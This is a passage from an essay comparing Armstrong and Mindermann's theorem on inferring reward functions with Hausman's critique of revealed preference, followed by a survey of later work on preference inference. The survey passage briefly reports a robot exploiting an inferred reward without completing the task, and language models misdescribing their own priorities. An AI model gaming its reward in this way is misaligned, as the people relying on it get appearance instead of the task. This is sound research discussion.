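- A sensible pair has to contain a great deal of detail about biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair must include how large this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the degenerate pairs, the person's error is the same at every step.
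- People disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore seems to contain information about whoever is judging, which the policy alone does not supply.
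- People have tried for thousands of years to find a simple way of getting from behaviour to preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call revealed preference the most explicit attempt, and object that failing to reach an achievable goal does not mean that someone wanted to fail.

The first argument is incomplete, because human behaviour is very complex. Suppose the shortest program that produces everything Priya does contains her goals and her biases, and works by applying one to the other. A search for the simplest pair would then find the sensible one first, since each degenerate pair would consist of that program plus a few lines. The proofs don't exclude this possibility. The long search for a method is some evidence against it, but short programs can be very hard to find. Physicists, for example, are still looking for the laws of nature.

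Still, there is no strong reason to expect the shortest program to divide neatly into goals and biases. A brain might be easier to describe as a set of habits and reactions, with no part that corresponds to a reward function. The conjecture seems plausible for that reason, but it is far from established. One reviewer had called the assumption behind it unjustified, but found the authors' later explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

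### Attempts to rescue simplicity

One reply is that degenerate explanations may be short but slow to run. To find which action scores 1, the greedy planner has to compute Priya's choice again for each available action, a thousand times if there are a thousand actions. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the planner which ignores rewards takes no longer than the policy itself. The greedy planner can also be fast if it can read the program for the reward function, because it can then detect that the reward is for matching the policy and run the policy once.

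Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, because in each one either the planner or the reward function is very simple. But an observer can divide the situations by some simple rule and use a different degenerate pair on each side. Priya might want nothing when she goes up, and want exactly what she does when she goes down. The observer can split the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion by moving the dividing line. This mixed pair may not be the simplest that meets the condition, but Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think that a sensible pair would be simpler.

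Readers of Armstrong's forum post suggested other conditions. One proposed that the planner should be much better than random at getting reward, but added that this could favour simple goals that are useful for many purposes over what the person really wants. Another described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich. He said that any account on which he would rather have stabbed himself is plainly wrong, and he thought a large set of such examples would rule out most of the bad reward functions. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that too many others remain, and that nobody had stated the "natural" assumptions in enough detail. Rejecting the stabbing account already requires an assumption about what people want, so the disagreement was over how much an observer must add to the behaviour.

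In a note to the post, an editor points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to the penalties that machine-learning researchers normally put on complicated solutions, though the editor thought it suggestive. Another NIPS reviewer was less worried in practice, because programs that use these penalties often perform well without finding the true reward. That is a fair answer when a machine only has to imitate someone, but it is less reassuring when the machine has to correct the person's mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still cites the result as a reason to train programs on some tasks where the reward is known.

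A commenter called Veedrac objected that the ease of adding two minus signs to a formula does not show that a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes is as simple as one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong answered in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that preferences are an interpretation others choose to make of a person, not a fact about that person. Veedrac replied that scientists can also assign higher numbers to colder things without making temperature subjective. Veedrac seems right on this point. The theorems show that behaviour and simplicity do not determine the reward function, but there could still be a fact about what Priya wants.

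### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions". These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can learn them from observation alone. Armstrong's later post *Normative assumptions* defines them by their ability to distinguish between planner–reward pairs that produce the same policy.

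Suppose Priya often steps out of the lift and says she wishes she had taken the stairs. Her remark is also behaviour, so it is already part of π. She may want exercise and regret her laziness, or she may like taking the lift and enjoy sounding energetic. An observer who assumes expressions of regret are sincere can reject the second explanation. But as with Hausman's example of Amy, the observer also needs some idea of when to believe her.

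People often make such judgements about one another, and they often agree. Most would call it a mistake to pay more for chocolate because of a social security number, but few would say the same of paying more because it tastes better. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If behaviour and a preference for simple explanations cannot produce these judgements, people must share further assumptions that they did not learn by observation. This inference depends on the unproved conjecture, because if the sensible explanation were also the simplest, people could agree just by finding it.

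Armstrong's explanation is that people evolved a capacity for empathy, which lets them model others as beings like themselves. This makes the usual account of someone's motives feel simple, although it would be complicated for a machine without that capacity. One commenter on his forum post thought such understanding works mostly among people who are already similar. The evidence in the original paper partly fits that view, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite disagreements between cultures about why people act as they do.

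## Where the two arguments agree and differ, and what has been recovered since 2019

The two arguments developed almost separately. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss Samuelson's revealed preference and cite Evans and colleagues, whose paper cites Hausman's book, but they do not cite Hausman themselves. Hausman's 2023 reply to his critics does not cite them either. Gabriel comes closer to joining the two literatures in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He considers whether an AI system should act on the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, and warns that inferring them may be impossible without "controversial assumptions about human rationality". In support, he cites Armstrong and Mindermann and a 1973 paper by the economist Amartya Sen.

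Later work mentions the connection briefly. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) write that the revealed preference approach relies on people choosing rationally, and so is not enough to show what they actually prefer. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls revealed preference theory "similar in spirit" to IRL, but adds that few people have used IRL to study revealed preferences.

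In both arguments, an observer sees a choice that depends on at least two things the observer cannot see. For Hausman these are preferences and beliefs, and for Armstrong and Mindermann they are the reward function and the planner. A change in one can cancel a change in the other and leave the choice the same.

### One poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that illustrates both arguments. Alice is playing poker against Bob and must either call (match his bet) or fold. She has a full house, and only one of the 990 hands that Bob could hold would beat it. But Bob has been playing very confidently, as if he had that hand. Alice calls. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win.

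Suppose Alice wins or loses 100 if she calls and gets 0 if she folds. She puts her chance of winning at a cautious 0.9 if she judges by the cards, and at 0.2 if she judges by Bob's manner. The table gives four explanations of her call.

| Alice as | Wants | Her estimate of her chance of winning | Value to her of calling | Option she picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler | Money | 0.9 | 90 − 10 = +80 | The better one |
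| Admirer | Bob to win | 0.2 | 80 − 20 = +60 | The better one |
| Contrary admirer | Bob to win | 0.9 | 10 − 90 = −80 | The worse one |
| Contrary gambler | Money | 0.2 | 20 − 80 = −60 | The worse one |

Hausman's argument needs only the gambler and the admirer, who want opposite things and each act sensibly given their beliefs. An observer can rule out the admirer on learning that Alice puts her chance at 0.9, or the gambler on learning that she puts it at 0.2. But the gambler and the contrary admirer have the same belief, so an observer who learns it still can't tell them apart.

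Watching more hands would not distinguish the gambler from the contrary admirer either. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice we could tell what a human Alice wanted by watching her when she knew Bob's cards. The gambler would call with a winning hand and the admirer with a losing one. But the contrary admirer wants to lose and reliably picks the worse option, so she plays every hand exactly as the gambler does.

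Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decision. They write two programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Someone reading the code could tell which Alice wants money, provided the names in it mean what they seem to mean. Brains have no such names, so an observer would have to work out what each part of the process represents. Even the code might not be enough, because the gambler's program does not represent a goal separately from the rule for calling, and so would also fit the contrary admirer.

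Armstrong and Mindermann refer readers to a longer discussion of the example, *Figuring out what Alice wants*. One participant concludes that preferences need to be defined without relying on behaviour, and proposes looking for their components in the brain.

### What Hausman's definition rules out

The contrary admirer breaks Hausman's assumption of choice determination, because she calls even though she knows she can fold and, given her beliefs, would rather fold. Hausman accepts that real people sometimes break his assumptions, for example by settling for an option that is good enough. But he also holds that preferences motivate action, so a ranking that reliably led Alice to choose whatever was lower on it would hardly count as a preference in his sense.

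Choice determination therefore serves as a normative assumption. It selects between two explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation, and no observation could establish it. Hausman builds it into what economists mean by "preference", whereas Armstrong and Mindermann would treat it as a premise that a programmer has to choose. The premise seems good here, because it is hard to say what would make it true that the contrary admirer wants Bob to win.

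*A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* (2016) argues that beliefs and preferences are not sufficient for choice, and that Hausman's account should also include "efficacy". On this view, someone can want a thing, know how to get it and still fail to act effectively. Adding efficacy would bring part of the planner into Hausman's account, along with the question of how often people fail.

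### Where mistakes belong

Hausman locates mistakes differently from Armstrong and Mindermann. Priya takes the lift up and the stairs down, knowing that both are available each time. For Hausman, preferences cover everything that affects a choice except beliefs and constraints, so she prefers the lift going up, partly because she is lazy. Armstrong and Mindermann's natural explanation attributes the laziness to the planner instead.

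When Priya's beliefs are true, Hausman's account of her comes very close to the degenerate pair that rewards her for whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann object to that pair because it implies that she never makes mistakes. Hausman can accept something like it because he does not assume that satisfying Priya's preferences is good for her. He has to separate her goals from her mistakes only when he advises economists to purify preferences before using them as evidence of welfare. The theorem therefore threatens purification more than it threatens his definition of preference, and it supports Infante and colleagues' doubts about finding an inner rational agent.

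Gabriel reaches a similar point in discussing AI. One goal Gabriel considers for an AI system is to do what a person would want if they were rational and informed. This would avoid many errors, but the designer would have to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences people actually show, and so would no longer rely only on observation.

This difference also affects how each argument can be answered. A strict revealed preference theorist could answer the theorem by saying that Priya's preferences simply are her choices, so there is nothing further to find. Hausman's examples of false beliefs and games count against that answer. An economist who accepts Hausman's argument might instead survey people's beliefs and then infer what they prefer in Hausman's sense, but the theorem would still apply when the economist tried to decide which of those preferences were mistakes.

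The theorem is more general than Hausman's argument, because the planner includes a person's false beliefs, such as Tony's mistake about the pizzeria, along with every other source of error. The theorem would also hold if the reward function stood for something other than a preference, since it depends only on how the planner and the reward function combine. But its generality comes partly from very odd planners, which a critic may dismiss. Hausman's argument is harder to dismiss this way, because it works even if everyone is perfectly rational.

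The two arguments also differ over what counts as extra evidence. Hausman wants economists to use what people say as well as what they choose, whereas the policy in the theorem already includes speech. This difference matters little in practice, because both arguments require an assumption about when to believe people.

### Assuming that people are noisily rational

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few weak assumptions, together with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest. Most applied work still uses a fairly strong assumption. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers who train language models on human ratings usually assume that raters are noisily rational, with a single fixed number, β, for how reliably they prefer the better answer.

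Researchers can recover a good deal with this assumption. Suleymanov's *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (2026) considers an AI agent that chooses on a person's behalf, sometimes following the person's preferences and sometimes its own. An economist can identify both sets of preferences if each produces choices by a noisy rule. But according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), ratings determine only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of answers that people have compared.

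Horter and colleagues relax the assumption by letting β vary. A language model estimates how likely it is that bias affected each rating, and the program lowers β when bias seems likely. In their default tests, three quarters of the labels favoured a biased answer, yet models trained with this method chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way. The researchers had identified a better answer to each test question, but nobody has established whether Priya should take the lift. Also, because β can fall towards 0 but never below it, the program can ignore a rating but cannot treat it as evidence for the opposite preference, as it would have to for the contrary admirer.

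### Learning from people whose goals are known

Another approach is to collect behaviour from people whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a program on many tasks, each with examples of behaviour and samples of the true reward, to predict the reward from the behaviour. This requires no theory of how people make mistakes, because the examples show how behaviour and goals are related. In the poker case, the examples would come from players known to want money and players known to want Bob to win, and the program would infer Alice's goal from which group she resembled.

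The main experiments used a simulated robot arm. In one, the demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards where an object should go without picking it up. The program inferred a reward function from the gestures, and a robot trained on that function closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average. A robot trained on the true reward closed 90%, and robots trained to imitate the gestures made no progress. In other tests, the demonstrator consistently reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the right one. The program did better with consistent errors than with very noisy behaviour, because it can learn to reverse a consistent error.

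It can do this only if the training examples show the direction of the error. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the inferred reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probability. This is the best estimate available, but it may be useless. For example, if half the players who call are gamblers and half are contrary admirers, the average is zero because their rewards are exact opposites.

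The proof also assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. So the programmer no longer has to assume that people are roughly rational, but must assume that Alice is like the people in the examples and that someone labelled their goals correctly. In these experiments a simulator supplied the labels. For human goals, someone would have to make the kind of judgement that, according to the theorem, cannot be derived from observation. When the labels covered too few situations, the program sometimes inferred a reward function that a robot could exploit without completing the task.

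### Asking about beliefs first

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, supplied the information that Hausman says is missing. They gave four language models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain disease. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They needed the probabilities for the reason Hausman gives, though they cite neither him nor Armstrong and Mindermann.

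Suppose a model assigns a disease a 20% probability and prefers diagnosing it to ruling it out. Diagnosing it has an 80% chance of being wrong, and ruling it out has a 20% chance, so the model must treat a missed case as at least four times as bad as a wrong diagnosis. If it had assigned a 50% probability, the same preference would only require it to treat a missed case as at least equally bad.

The researchers used a noisy-rationality formula to find the costs that best explained each model's decisions. Together with the stated probabilities, these costs matched between 61% and 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the models described their own priorities badly.

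The stated probabilities might also be wrong. Adding random errors of about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5%, and rewording the question made little difference. A consistent error would matter more. If a model gave a probability of 20% but acted on one of 50%, the estimate of the weight it placed on missed cases could be four times too high.

Beliefs and preferences were also hard to change separately. When the researchers put the true probability in the prompt, the models acted as if they had become more averse to deferring. Predictions that assumed only their beliefs had changed correlated weakly and negatively (−0.26) with the actual improvement in their decisions. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the predictions also used preferences fitted to the new decisions. Telling a decision maker the facts may therefore be a poor way to find out what it preferred beforehand.

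### Changing what the person experiences

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an observer can detect a bias in how someone perceives results. In their model, a user repeatedly picks from several options, each with a fixed chance of success that neither the user nor the observer knows. The user learns from experience and picks by Thompson sampling: they draw a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs, then take the option with the highest rate. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

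Suppose the user has a fixed bias and perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with true success rate μ then seems to succeed at the rate

uμ + v(1 − μ).

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user makes choices with exactly the same probabilities as an unbiased user in a world where that is the true rate. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, for example, an option that succeeds 90% of the time seems to succeed 35% of the time, and one that succeeds 10% of the time seems to succeed 75% of the time. The user comes to favour the worse option, as an unbiased user would if the rates really were 35% and 75%. No method that uses only choices can tell the two users apart better than guessing, and the programs the researchers trained to do so were right about half the time.

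Both users here have the same goal, to succeed. The observer cannot separate the user's perception from the state of the world, so the finding is closer to Tony's false belief about the pizzeria than to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The finding also depends on hiding the outcomes from the observer. In the simulations, an observer who could see them learned which user was biased.

Confirmation bias is easier to expose, because it changes with the user's beliefs. In the model, the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. The observer can therefore test for the bias by making a favoured option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the user keeps choosing it, since an unbiased user soon gives it up. In one set of simulations, this test identified the bias with 95% accuracy after about 16 rounds if the observer could make the user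 stay with the option, and after about 27 if the user was free to leave.

The proof assumes that both kinds of user choose by Thompson sampling and start the test with the same beliefs, which the observer knows. It also assumes that the user is already confident in the option and that the bias is strong enough to hide nearly all the failures. With a weaker bias, the version that left users free to switch did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds.

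The test also fails for some fixed biases. If a user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, then v = 0, and a forced failure looks the same to this user as to an unbiased one. Biechy and colleagues prove that no series of forced failures can reveal this bias. They leave open which interventions would expose other fixed biases, and whether choices alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

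They have not tried the method on people, and they think 16 failures in a row would frustrate users or drive them away. They also call for a strict ban on fabricating results, and say that safe tests need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. A user who keeps choosing an option after a run of forced failures may be right about it, since the observer caused the failures.
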